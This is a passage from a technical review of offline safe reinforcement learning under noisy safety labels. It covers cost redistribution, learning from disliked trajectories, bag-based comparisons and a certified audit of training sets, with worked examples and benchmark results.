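Rare hazards are more vulnerable to even occasional mistakes. If the dataset contains only three recordings of a hazard and the evaluator misses each with 30% probability, the chance of missing at least two is 22%, and two misses are enough to give the step a cost of 0. Chirra and colleagues train online, so the evaluator can mark new trajectories as the policy changes, which isn't possible in offline training.

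*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* uses segment labels for offline training. In its benchmark tests, a program labels each segment by comparing its true cost with a threshold scaled to the segment's length. With a threshold of 20 over 1,000 steps, a 100-step segment may have a cost of at most 2. A trajectory with a total cost of 10 is therefore safe, but if all of that cost falls in one segment, that segment is labeled unsafe. Dividing a trajectory can thus create false alarms even when the annotator makes no mistake. In the method that Chirra and colleagues propose, shorter segments instead reduce false alarms, because fewer harmless steps share a label with an unsafe one.

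### Dividing one stop signal among the steps

Gelo and colleagues work with less information, only one stop signal for each unsafe trajectory. The signal marks when the danger became unacceptable but not which earlier actions led to it. Because the cost is nonzero only at the end of an unsafe trajectory, a cost critic trained on this signal has difficulty learning the risk of earlier steps.

Their method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), spreads the cost over the whole trajectory. Each trajectory has a label C(τ), which is 1 if the supervisor stopped it and 0 otherwise, and the recording ends at the stop. A sequence model learns to predict this label from the steps so far. Gelo and colleagues use an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The cost of each step is then the change in the prediction,

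$$\tilde c_t=\hat C(\text{first } t \text{ steps})-\hat C(\text{first } t-1 \text{ steps})+\delta_t,$$

where the prediction before the first step is 0. The correction δ_t is also 0 except at the final step, where it equals C(τ) minus the model's last prediction.

The table shows an invented trajectory of five steps. The last column shows what happens if an annotator wrongly labels the trajectory safe but the model makes the same predictions because it has learned from many similar trajectories.

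| Step | Event | Prediction | Cost, label 1 | Cost, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car follows the traffic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | It speeds up | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | It changes lane behind a slower vehicle | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | It closes the gap | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | It comes too close | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the correct label, the final step gets the 0.20 by which the prediction rose, plus a correction of 0.10. In the sum of all the costs, each prediction is added once and subtracted once, so the predictions cancel and only C(τ) is left. Gelo and colleagues use this to prove that the redistributed costs allow exactly the same policies as the original labels and have the same best policy, however inaccurate the sequence model is.

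The proof also applies to false labels. A dangerous trajectory labelled safe has a total cost of 0 before and after redistribution, so RCI cannot correct the total, but it does change which steps carry the error. In the example, the first four steps keep their costs and the whole error is assigned to the final step, so coming too close to another vehicle gets a negative cost, as if it made the episode safer. If four out of five similar trajectories had correct labels, the average cost of that step would be 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.10, which is still positive but much too low.

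The equivalence also applies to whole trajectories, while some algorithms use the remaining cost at each step. At the last step of the example, the remaining cost is 1 under the original label but 0.30 after redistribution. Gelo and colleagues suggest that CPQ could replace BCQ-Lag, the algorithm they used, without modification. But with a limit of 0.5, CPQ's test would reject the last step under the original label and accept it after redistribution, even though every label is correct.

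Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns which situations tend to precede a violation, not which actions cause one. If drivers often brake hard just before a near-collision, the model's prediction may rise when the car brakes, and braking would then be assigned part of the cost.

### Moved stops and flipped labels

The experiments compare RCI with three alternatives, all of which train the policy with BCQ-Lag. "Reward-only" ignores cost. "Sparse" assigns the whole cost to the stopping point. "Hazard" uses a classifier that estimates whether a step belongs to an unsafe trajectory and whether it is the stopping point.

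With correct labels, RCI had a lower violation rate than Sparse and Hazard on the highway task. Gelo and colleagues report an overall reduction of roughly fivefold across that task and one in which a robot arm must avoid a hazardous region. They show each method's violation rate in a bar chart but don't give the values. They found no statistically significant loss of return compared with the unconstrained policy (p = 0.35), but with five runs per method, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

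Both noise tests used the highway task, with three seeds and 1,000 evaluation episodes per seed, and counted true violations. The timing test moved the stop in each unsafe trajectory by a random multiple of five steps, up to 15 in either direction. The label test flipped the labels of a random 20% of trajectories and gave each safe trajectory relabelled unsafe a stop at a random step. In both tests, the violation rates of Sparse and Hazard changed more than RCI's, and returns stayed stable. These results also appear only as bar charts, so it is not possible to say how many extra violations either kind of error caused.

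The timing test is easier for RCI than for its competitors because RCI's sequence model learns from the total label, which is 1 wherever the stop is. Moving the stop therefore doesn't affect RCI unless it also changes where the recording ends, whereas Sparse assigns its entire cost to the wrong step. The result supports using RCI when supervisors react late or early, but it doesn't show that RCI can detect or correct mistakes.

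The effect also depends on when the researchers cut the recordings. If they had already removed everything after the true stop, they could not have moved a stop later. Shifts of 0, 5, 10 and 15 steps would then all have left the stop in place, so about four in seven trajectories would have had no error. A supervisor who reacts late would instead produce a recording that continues past the first dangerous moment.

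Flipped labels are a harder test for RCI because they change the totals, but random flips in both directions preserve much of the information. With 20% of labels flipped, driving that always leads to a violation is labelled unsafe 80% of the time, and driving that never does is labelled unsafe 20% of the time. The difference shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, but the dangerous driving is still labelled unsafe more often, and a sequence model with enough data can learn this.

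Flips in both directions also partly cancel in the average recorded cost. In the version of BCQ-Lag that Gelo and colleagues use, the multiplier λ depends on this average in each batch. In the earlier example, random flips lowered the recorded share of unsafe trajectories only from 60% to 56%. Relabelling a fifth of the unsafe trajectories and none of the safe ones, as a filter like DSRL's would, would lower it to 48%. RCI's result may therefore not carry over to errors that only mark unsafe trajectories as safe.

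The researchers also kept the cost limit they had selected with clean labels. This isolates the effect of noise on training, but an engineer with only noisy labels would have to use those labels to choose the limit too.

### Learning from disliked trajectories

An annotator may find it easier to collect a few examples of bad behaviour than to judge every trajectory. *OSIL* presents a method that learns from a small set of disliked trajectories and a large unlabelled set, both with high returns. It trains a cost model so that a disliked trajectory τ_N tends to have a higher total cost than an unlabelled trajectory τ_U, by maximising

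$$\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}}.$$

The policy then imitates the unlabelled data, with a penalty for actions that the learned costs mark as risky.

Some of these comparisons are wrong even without annotator errors, because the unlabelled set also contains dangerous trajectories. The method relies on the disliked set being worse on average. In the task used for the noise test, a simulated robot must circle an area without crossing its boundaries. The mean cost was 248 for the 50 disliked trajectories and 130 for the 673 unlabelled ones.

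The researchers replaced 10 of the 50 disliked trajectories (20%) with samples from the unlabelled set. OSIL still did better than all the baselines over five seeds. In a further test, they replaced 0, 10, 20 and 50% of the disliked trajectories, and OSIL's performance declined as the share increased. The paper presents both results as charts without printed values. It calls the method robust to label noise, which fairly describes its lead over the baselines at 20%, but more noise still made it perform worse.

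The averages help explain why the method did not fail outright. With 20% false examples, the disliked set's mean cost would fall from 248 to about 224, and with 50% to about 189. Both are well above 130, so the comparisons are still correct on average.

The test is also milder than the percentages suggest. The replacements came from a set with a mean cost of 130, far above 80, the highest threshold that DSRL uses for this group of tasks. Some of the supposedly false examples were therefore probably dangerous, and the policy would have been right to avoid them. Using replacements of known low cost would have been a stricter test.

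In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers included low-return trajectories in both the disliked and the unlabelled sets. None of the methods learned a safe policy on either task tested. The researchers attribute this to the many ways a robot can earn a low return, such as standing still or circling. A small disliked set covers few of them and contains too few examples of high-cost behaviour for the methods to learn what is dangerous.

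### Averaging over bags of trajectories

The same researchers developed a related method that compares groups of trajectories instead of single ones. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, call these groups bags. They draw K trajectories from the disliked set and K from the unlabelled set, then train a cost model to give the disliked bag a higher average cost. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the probability that an unlabelled bag contains at least one is

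$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

With α = 30%, the probability of including at least one safe trajectory is 30% for a single trajectory and 94% for a bag of eight. One safe trajectory is enough to make the unlabelled bag's average cost lower if all the dangerous trajectories have the same cost, but it may not be if their costs differ.

The method uses short segments instead of whole trajectories to save computation. This creates false labels, because a dangerous trajectory can contain long stretches of harmless behaviour. Burnwal and colleagues argue that large bags tolerate such errors, since the average cost of a disliked bag should still be higher.

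For example, suppose that 40% of the segments from disliked trajectories are dangerous, compared with 20% of unlabelled segments. If each bag contains one segment, the disliked bag has the higher true cost only 32% of the time, and most comparisons are ties. With 128 segments in each bag, it has the higher cost more than 99.9% of the time. If half of the disliked trajectories were actually random unlabelled ones, the share of dangerous segments would fall from 40% to 30%, but a disliked bag of 128 segments would still have the higher cost about 96% of the time.

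Burnwal and colleagues tested bags of 1, 8, 16, 64 and 128 on a task in which a simulated swimmer must stay within a speed limit. Costs fell as the bags grew, then levelled off. With bags of 128, the cost was similar for segments of 1, 5 and 10 steps. These experiments support the argument about harmless segments, but they do not vary the number of trajectories that the annotator mislabelled.

Larger bags cannot completely average away the annotator's mistakes, because there are only 50 disliked trajectories to draw from. If ten of them are mislabeled, about 20% of the segments in every large disliked bag will come from mislabeled trajectories. Averaging makes the comparison more reliable but does not restore the contrast lost to these errors. It also does not protect against a consistent mistake. If the annotator dislikes every trajectory in which the car brakes hard, a larger bag will only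 make it clearer that disliked trajectories contain more braking.

### Unsafe trajectories among the safe demonstrations

An error in a set of safe examples has the opposite effect, making dangerous behaviour look acceptable. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of demonstrations that is safe but may be slow, and another that earns high returns but may be dangerous. The method of the same name tries to match the high-return behaviour while staying among states and actions that occur in the safe set.

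A classifier scores how typical each state-action pair is of the safe set, compared with a large unlabelled set. The method accepts pairs that score above a cut-off, which it chooses so that it rejects less than a fixed share of the safe set's own pairs (1% in most of the experiments).

The main theorem states that, under further conditions, an ideal policy of this kind with high probability never visits the unsafe region. It assumes that all the behaviour in the safe set really is safe. If the set includes a dangerous trajectory, the policy can stay in the supposedly safe region and still be dangerous.

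Seo and colleagues tested this kind of error on another circling task, with 200 safe and 200 high-return demonstrations. They replaced a growing share of the safe demonstrations with trajectories whose costs exceeded the limit. DexDICE and DemoDICE-S, a variant that matches the safe demonstrations more directly, kept relatively high returns and low costs under moderate corruption. The other methods deteriorated significantly. The results cover a single task and are again shown in a chart without printed values.

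The cut-off limits how much contamination the method can filter out. Suppose 5% of the demonstrations in the safe set are mislabelled, and a tenth of the steps in each mislabelled demonstration are dangerous. Dangerous steps then make up 0.5% of the safe set, so a cut-off that rejects 1% of steps could remove all of them if the classifier ranked them lowest. If 20% of the demonstrations are mislabelled, dangerous steps make up 2% of the set, and at least half of them will pass the same cut-off. A stricter cut-off could reject more of them, but it would also remove safe behaviour.

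With 200 demonstrations in this test, the classifier had many correct examples to offset the false ones. Seo and colleagues' main benchmark uses only ten safe demonstrations per task, so a single mislabeled one would make up 10% of the set.

### Random, mistimed and borderline errors

The errors in these experiments are mostly random, but a person is probably more likely to misjudge a trajectory close to the cost threshold than an obvious crash. The invented dataset shows how much this matters. Before any errors, it has 400 safe trajectories with a mean cost of 10 and 600 unsafe ones with a mean of 60, and the threshold is 20. An annotator marks each trajectory safe or unsafe, and BC-Safe imitates those marked safe.

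| Errors | Trajectories imitated | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 safe | 10.0 |
| Stops marked too early or late | 400 safe | 10.0 |
| 20% of marks flipped at random | 320 safe, 120 unsafe | 23.6 |
| The same number flipped, all near the threshold | 320 safe, 120 unsafe | 12.1 |
| 120 unsafe trajectories missed, all with the same hazard | 400 safe, 120 unsafe | 21.5 |

In the borderline case, the misjudged safe trajectories have an assumed mean cost of 18 and the misjudged unsafe ones 23. Random and borderline errors produce the same number of wrong labels here, but only the random errors push the policy over the threshold. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to safety.

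The random flips and the single missed hazard have similar effects on BC-Safe. A cost critic could dilute the random flips by averaging them with correct labels, but the missed hazard has no correct labels. The methods of Chirra et al., Gelo et al. and Burnwal et al. would have the same difficulty with the missed hazard, because they all need correct judgments to outweigh wrong ones for the same kind of behaviour.

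Errors near the threshold can still do harm if they all go in the same direction. An annotator who accepts trajectories with costs of up to 30 has in effect raised the threshold from 20 to 30. The best policy often lies close to the limit, especially where risk increases return, so the learner may use all of the extra allowance.

Seo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, although they designed it to test how their results depended on how the dataset was built. They chose the ten safe demonstrations using cost limits from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal limit, but always evaluated the policy against the normal limit. The table gives the true cost relative to the normal limit, averaged over five seeds.

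| Task | Strict, 0.5 × limit | Normal | Lenient, 1.5 × limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circling | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Drone, circling | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

No policy exceeded the limit, and costs did not consistently rise with leniency. This is encouraging, but the lenient limit allowed unsafe demonstrations without requiring them, so some sets of ten may have contained few or none.

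Other experiments leave out many of the doubtful cases. Burnwal and colleagues built their data from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the high-return trajectories, and the OSIL researchers drew their disliked examples from the top 30% by cost. Real annotators would also have to judge trajectories with intermediate costs.

Wrong comparisons between trajectories may do less damage if a separate check follows. In Haroon and Fleming's method, flipped preferences worsen the ranking of trajectories but do not invalidate the safety certificate.

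### Evidence from human annotators

A search found no study that measures how often human safety labels for offline reinforcement learning are wrong, or how often annotators disagree about them. An automatic checker placed the stops in Gelo and colleagues' experiments, and the noise tests in the OSIL and DexDICE papers started from simulator costs. The researchers therefore chose the shares of false labels in these tests rather than estimating them from human error.

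*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* includes a test in which real people compared simulated driving at intersections and in U-turns and marked it safe or unsafe. The researchers collected each kind of judgment in a separate run and shuffled the order to keep one kind from influencing another. People also assessed the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each trajectory.

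| Method | Safe at intersections | Safe in U-turns |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, the proposed method | 87% | 83% |
| One overall preference instead of separate judgments | 80% | 73% |
| Learned rewards and costs, then CDT | 70% | 55% |

The results suggest that separate questions about safety are useful, but with ten trajectories for each of three seeds, the difference between the first two methods is only a few trajectories. The results also do not show how accurate the labels were. The experiments used human judgments for both training and evaluation, so if people tended to overlook a certain danger in training, they may also have overlooked it in evaluation, and the policy would still have scored well.

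Seo and colleagues also used human data. An operator drove a mobile robot around obstacles with a joystick, making ten deliberately cautious runs and ten aggressive ones. The "safe" label describes how the operator meant to drive. The robot trained with DexDICE reached its goal in all ten trials and never came within 0.65 metres of an obstacle, the threshold for a violation. A policy that simply imitated the cautious runs was within that distance 3.8% of the time. The policy may have drifted from the operator's driving, or some of the cautious runs may have been unsafe by this measure. Checking the distances recorded in those ten runs would distinguish these explanations and directly measure the labelling error.

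The best evidence on the pattern of real errors comes from the driving records described at the start. The automatic filter for driving logs lost 8% of crashes and 19% of near-crashes. The near-crash figure is close to the 20% in the flip test, but the filter made more errors on the milder events, as the borderline model predicts. Losing near-crashes also only hides danger, whereas the flip test also labeled some safe data as dangerous. In the street images, many of the objects that annotators missed were small, which again suggests that errors concentrate on the harder cases. The truck missing from the Lyft data shows that people sometimes miss obvious dangers too.

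Having two people mark the same trajectories would be a cheap way to start measuring human error. If both made mistakes independently at the same rate e, they would disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the trajectories. An error rate of 20%, as in the flip test, would produce disagreement on 32% of them, and disagreement on 10% would suggest an error rate of about 5%. The calculation would miss mistakes that both people made, such as failing to notice a motorcycle hidden from the camera, so the researchers would also need to compare some marks with measured distances or other sensor data. They could then record how far each disputed trajectory was from the limit to see whether random flips or borderline errors are the better model.

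## Auditing the training set with a small trusted sample

A developer who doubts the safety labels could pay careful reviewers to check a small random sample of the recorded trajectories. Haroon and Fleming's method, certified safety curation, uses such a sample to test whether a selected training set is clean enough to use. If the set passes, the method certifies that its share of unsafe trajectories is probably below a chosen limit; otherwise it issues no certificate. The method needs no cost labels on individual steps.

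### Ranking trajectories from short clips

The method starts with a safety score. A labeller compares two clips of 30 steps each and picks the safer one. From 1,000 such pairs, Haroon and Fleming train a network V that gives every state a number, so that the estimated probability of clip 1 being safer than clip 2 is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\sum_{s\in \text{clip 2}}V(s)-\sum_{s\in \text{clip 1}}V(s)\big)} .$$

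A trajectory's score is the average of V over all its states. The comparisons constrain only sums over clips, so the value of a single state is unreliable. Averaging over hundreds of states removes most of the noise.

Haroon and Fleming then select whole trajectories, because selecting individual safe steps can break up safe behaviour. If a fifth of the trajectories are safe throughout, and each step in the rest has a 70% chance of being safe, then 76% of all steps are safe. A policy that copied this mixture at every step would stay safe for ten steps only 6% of the time (0.76¹⁰), while one cloned from the fully safe trajectories would always be safe. In the DSRL experiments, cloning every truly safe clip kept the average cost within the threshold on only two of 15 tasks, whereas BC-Safe, which cloned whole trajectories, did so on 12.

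### The audit

Next, Haroon and Fleming draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole dataset. A trusted labeller marks each one safe or unsafe, depending on whether its cost return exceeds κ. The researchers then try cut-offs on the safety score that keep the top 15% of trajectories, the top 20%, and so on up to 70%.

For each cut-off, the test counts the audited trajectories above it and how many of those are unsafe. It then calculates the probability of finding so few unsafe ones if the unsafe share of the selection were just over α, the tolerated share. The cut-off passes if this probability is at most δ. The main experiments use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1.

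About 30 of the 200 audited trajectories will be in the top 15%. If a quarter of that selection were unsafe, the probability of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories among the 30 would be approximately

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{30}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{30-k}\approx 0.098 .$$

The cut-off therefore passes with four unsafe trajectories. With five, the probability would be 0.20 and it would fail. Certifying a limit of 25% requires that at most 13% of the audited trajectories in the selection be unsafe.

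The formula above is a binomial approximation. Haroon and Fleming use the exact hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the dataset's finite size. Manufacturers use the same distribution to decide whether to accept a batch of parts after inspecting a few. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on such inspections, gives 10% as the customary risk of accepting a bad batch, the same as δ here.

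If the strictest cut-off passes, the researchers try the next one. They stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed. This procedure comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). Trying twelve cut-offs would ordinarily give twelve chances of a false pass. But with a fixed order, the researchers can end up with a bad cut-off only if the first bad one passes, which has a probability of at most δ. Without a fixed order, they could divide δ by twelve, but then only one unsafe trajectory in 30 would be acceptable. On PointGoal1, where a simulated robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, this would have reduced the share of audits that end in a certificate from 65% to 30%.

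For the selected training set S, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,S\text{ is certified and its unsafe share exceeds }\alpha\,\big]\le\delta ,$$

where the probability is over the random choice of trajectories to audit. If no cut-off passes, the method falls back on a small selection of the highest-scoring trajectories and reports it as uncertified. In either case, it trains the policy by behaviour cloning.

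The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, as long as the researchers fix it before drawing the audit sample, so they could audit a selection based on corrupted labels. In the invented dataset, the faulty labels mark 460 trajectories as safe, 60 of them wrongly. An audit of 200 trajectories would include about 92 of the 460. About 12 of those 92 would be dangerous, and the selection would easily pass at α = 0.25. The audit would also include about 16 of the 80 trajectories that match CDT's request for a high return. About 12 of those 16 would be dangerous, but the selection could pass with at most one, so it would fail even though it looks best according to the original labels.

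However, the certificate limits how many trajectories are unsafe but not how dangerous they are. If a quarter of a selection from the invented dataset were unsafe, its average cost would be 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5, above the threshold of 20. Haroon and Fleming also tried certifying the average cost directly. This stricter version gave certificates only on PointGoal1, and in only 5 to 8% of audits.

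### Results on the benchmark

On 15 DSRL tasks, with cost thresholds of 20 or 25, the full procedure kept the average cost within the threshold as often as BC-Safe did.

| Method | Safety labels used | Tasks within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | None | 2 of 15 |
| Certified safety curation, including the fallback | 1,000 comparisons and 200 trajectories | 12 of 15 |
| Cloning a selection made by a classifier | 200 trajectories | 11 of 15 |
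| BC-Safe | Every trajectory | 12 of 15 |
| CDT | Every step | 5 of 15 |
| CPQ | Every step | 4 of 15 |
| COptiDICE | Every step | 2 of 15 |

But the method certified its selection on only four of the 15 tasks. The other eight successes came from the fallback, which has no guarantee.

The classifier's result suggests that the comparisons contribute little to the policy's safety. Their main advantage is that they leave all 200 trajectory labels free for the audit, but this advantage was small. When Haroon and Fleming used half the labels to train the classifier and half for the audit, 9% of runs ended in a certificate, compared with 11% for the original method.

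The number of labels needed depends on how clean the best selection is. On PointGoal1, the cleanest selection was about 12% unsafe, and 140 labels were enough to obtain a certificate in half of the audits. Reaching that rate took about 500 labels on the half-cheetah task, where the cleanest selection was 19% unsafe, and more than 1,000 on CarGoal2, a harder navigation task, where it was 21% unsafe. If every selection is more than 25% unsafe, no number of labels can produce a correct certificate.

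In another test, on a drone task, the procedure reduced the cost to zero, but the return was only 42, compared with 383 when cloning all the data.

### Errors in the comparisons

Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the clip comparisons at random, but the audit still measured each selection with correct labels. The probability of a false certificate reached the permitted 10% once, on PointGoal1, and never exceeded it.

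With 30% of comparisons flipped, the safe share of the selection fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 on Swimmer, a speed-limit task. But on the walker task, flipping 5% of the comparisons raised the certification rate from 46% to 77%. Haroon and Fleming suggest that a little noise kept the network from fitting unreliable extreme scores.

They also simulated a labeller who mostly makes mistakes when two clips are similarly dangerous. This labeller got between 5% and 15% of the comparisons wrong. The safe share barely changed on the navigation tasks but fell by 33 points on Swimmer. The false-certificate rate reached 8%, still within the limit.

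Real comparisons could be harder than these. The researchers took the clips from the quarter of trajectories with the lowest costs and the quarter with the highest, which probably made many of the cost differences large. A developer without cost labels would not know which trajectories would give such easy comparisons.

### Errors in the audit

The guarantee depends on correct audit labels. In these experiments, the simulator supplied both the audit labels and the comparisons, so the study does not test how well human auditors would do.

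Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a formula for a similar problem, testing language models with an imperfect automatic judge. Let u be the true unsafe share, d the fraction of unsafe cases that the judge detects, and f the fraction of safe cases that it wrongly marks unsafe. The recorded share is then

$$f+(d-f)\,u .$$

If auditors miss one unsafe trajectory in ten and raise no false alarms, an apparent unsafe share of 25% means a true share of 27.8%. To keep the true share below 25%, they would have to set the limit on the apparent share at 22.5% and accept at most three unsafe trajectories in 30 instead of four. Without this adjustment, a selection that was exactly 25% unsafe would pass the first test about 16% of the time instead of 10%.

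False alarms have the opposite effect. If auditors wrongly flag one in ten good items and miss one in ten bad ones, a true bad share of 25% looks like 30%, which makes the audit stricter. Studies of related tests have found the same pattern. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a test for deciding which verdicts of an automatic judge to accept. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped at random, the error rate stayed below its 10% limit, but many versions of the test accepted almost nothing. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims made by models that describe images, flipping 15% of the labels raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%.

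Label errors that all go in one direction are more dangerous than random ones. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, found that random errors usually made their statistical guarantees more cautious. But when they relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common one, the true answer fell outside the predicted set more often than the guarantee allowed. They compare this to a medical dataset in which annotators mark rare abnormal cases as normal. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that an attacker who chooses which labels to change can break such a guarantee by changing only a few.

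The figure of 27.8% also assumes that auditors miss unsafe trajectories at the same rate in the selection as elsewhere. Suppose that 60 of the 600 unsafe trajectories in the invented dataset involve a hazard that the camera never shows, and that these are the only ones the auditors miss. Their overall miss rate is still one in ten. The people comparing clips can't see the hazard either, so the score may rank all 60 among the safest. The top 15% could then consist of these 60 plus 90 truly safe trajectories. The auditors would find nothing wrong and the selection would pass, although 40% of it was unsafe.

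### Cloning and CDT on the same selections

Haroon and Fleming also trained CDT on certified selections. At α = 0.25, they used three selections for each of the four certified tasks and three random seeds per selection. CDT stayed within the cost threshold in all 36 runs, including nine on selections whose true unsafe share was slightly or moderately above 25%. When trained on the full data, CDT exceeded the threshold by nearly half on average in both navigation tasks.

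CDT's lower cost came with a much lower return. On PointGoal1, its average return fell from 20.2 on the full data to 5.2 on the main certified selection, while its cost fell from 36.8 to 5.4. Behaviour cloning had a return of 7.5 and a cost of 8.8.

With α = 0.40, the selections could contain more unsafe trajectories. Cloning stayed within the threshold on 22 of 24 selections, and CDT on 14. CDT exceeded the threshold on at least one selection for every navigation task. The table shows the five tasks on which either method failed, with the selections ordered by their share of unsafe trajectories.

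| Task and threshold | Unsafe share | Cost after cloning | Cost after CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 25 | 28%, 30%, 32% | 11.1, 13.8, 16.1 | 28.7, 53.5, 45.7 |
| PointGoal2, 25 | 26%, 32%, 37% | 15.6, 16.4, 22.0 | 27.0, 14.2, 33.3 |
| CarGoal1, 25 | 29%, 32%, 36% | 9.5, 8.7, 8.7 | 17.5, 18.9, 36.2 |
| CarGoal2, 25 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 19.7, 16.0, 18.8 | 35.5, 47.9, 49.6 |
| Swimmer, 20 | 23%, 33%, 45% | 12, 96, 66 | 9, 18, 20 |

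According to Haroon and Fleming, the navigation results arose because cloning averages over all the trajectories, while conditioning CDT on a high return leads it to the unsafe ones. This fits the earlier prediction that selective methods would suffer more from outliers. On PointGoal1, CDT's return was about twice that of cloning, as expected if CDT was imitating riskier trajectories.

But the experiment does not test the prediction about false labels, because CDT had the correct cost of every step and could have used those costs to avoid the unsafe trajectories. On the full data, however, CDT hardly responded to its cost target in these tasks. On CarGoal1, its average cost was 37.8 with a target of 25 and 40.9 with a target of 5. A direct test would give the unsafe trajectories false low costs and retrain both methods on the same selections.

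### Why safe data can produce an unsafe policy

Liu, Cullen and colleagues certify the return of a policy trained on poisoned data, whereas Haroon and Fleming certify only the contents of a training set. On Swimmer, training sets that met the limit on unsafe trajectories still produced policies with costs above the threshold. At α = 0.25, the fallback selection was 14.5% unsafe, so it met the 25% limit even though the audit had not certified it, but the cloned policy's average cost was 58.9, almost three times the threshold. BC-Safe's training set contained no unsafe trajectories, and its policy still had an average cost of 37.

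A larger selection, based on a less cautious estimate of how much of the Swimmer data was safe, gave an average cost of 14.6. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the fallback had discarded data the policy needed. Costs varied widely between training runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Too little data also seems to explain why contrastive preference learning, a method that trains a policy directly from comparisons, failed on the three walker selections certified at α = 0.25. Its average costs on them were between 35 and 63, above the threshold of 20, while its cost on the full data was about 17.

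Cloning errors can also build up as the policy drifts from the recorded behaviour. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that these errors can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the controlled system is stable.

Cleaner data usually helped. Across 235 pairs of selections and cloned policies, the unsafe share explained 41% of the variation in cost within tasks. Because most of the variation remains unexplained, a developer still has to test the finished policy. Haroon and Fleming ran 2,000 new episodes for each trained policy and calculated an upper limit on its expected cost. On ten of the 15 tasks, the limit was within the threshold for every training run. This test gives stronger evidence about the policy than the audit does, but it requires running the policy and measuring costs correctly.

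### When a certificate is likely to be wrong

The 10% limit on false certificates is a percentage of all audits, including those that end in refusal, so the share of issued certificates that are false can be much higher. Haroon and Fleming measured this share by repeating the audit with 2,000 random samples for each trained score. The table shows results for audits of 200 trajectories at α = 0.25.

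| Task | Audits ending in a certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker | 49% | Less than 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| Half-cheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% |

On PointGoal2 and the ant task, more than 25% of the remaining trajectories were unsafe even at the strictest cut-off. The audit rarely issued a certificate for these tasks. The few it did issue came from unusually clean samples, and all of them were false.

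The probability that a certificate is false is at most δ divided by the probability that an audit ends in a certificate. For PointGoal1, this bound is 0.10/0.65, or about 15%. If only 10% of audits ended in a certificate, the bound would be 100%, which is uninformative.

A developer with a single audit sample doesn't know how often other samples would have led to a certificate. Haroon and Fleming estimate this rate from the same sample's labels. On PointGoal1 the estimate averaged 59%, close to the true 65%. It was less reliable on PointGoal2, where accuracy mattered more because every certificate was false. There it averaged 16%, about three times the true rate, and the resulting upper limit on the share of certificates that were false averaged only 65%.

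Repeating a failed audit raises the chance of a false certificate. If a developer audited PointGoal2 with ten separate random samples, the probability of at least one false certificate would be about 40%. Developers should therefore fix the number of audits in advance and report every refusal along with any certificate.
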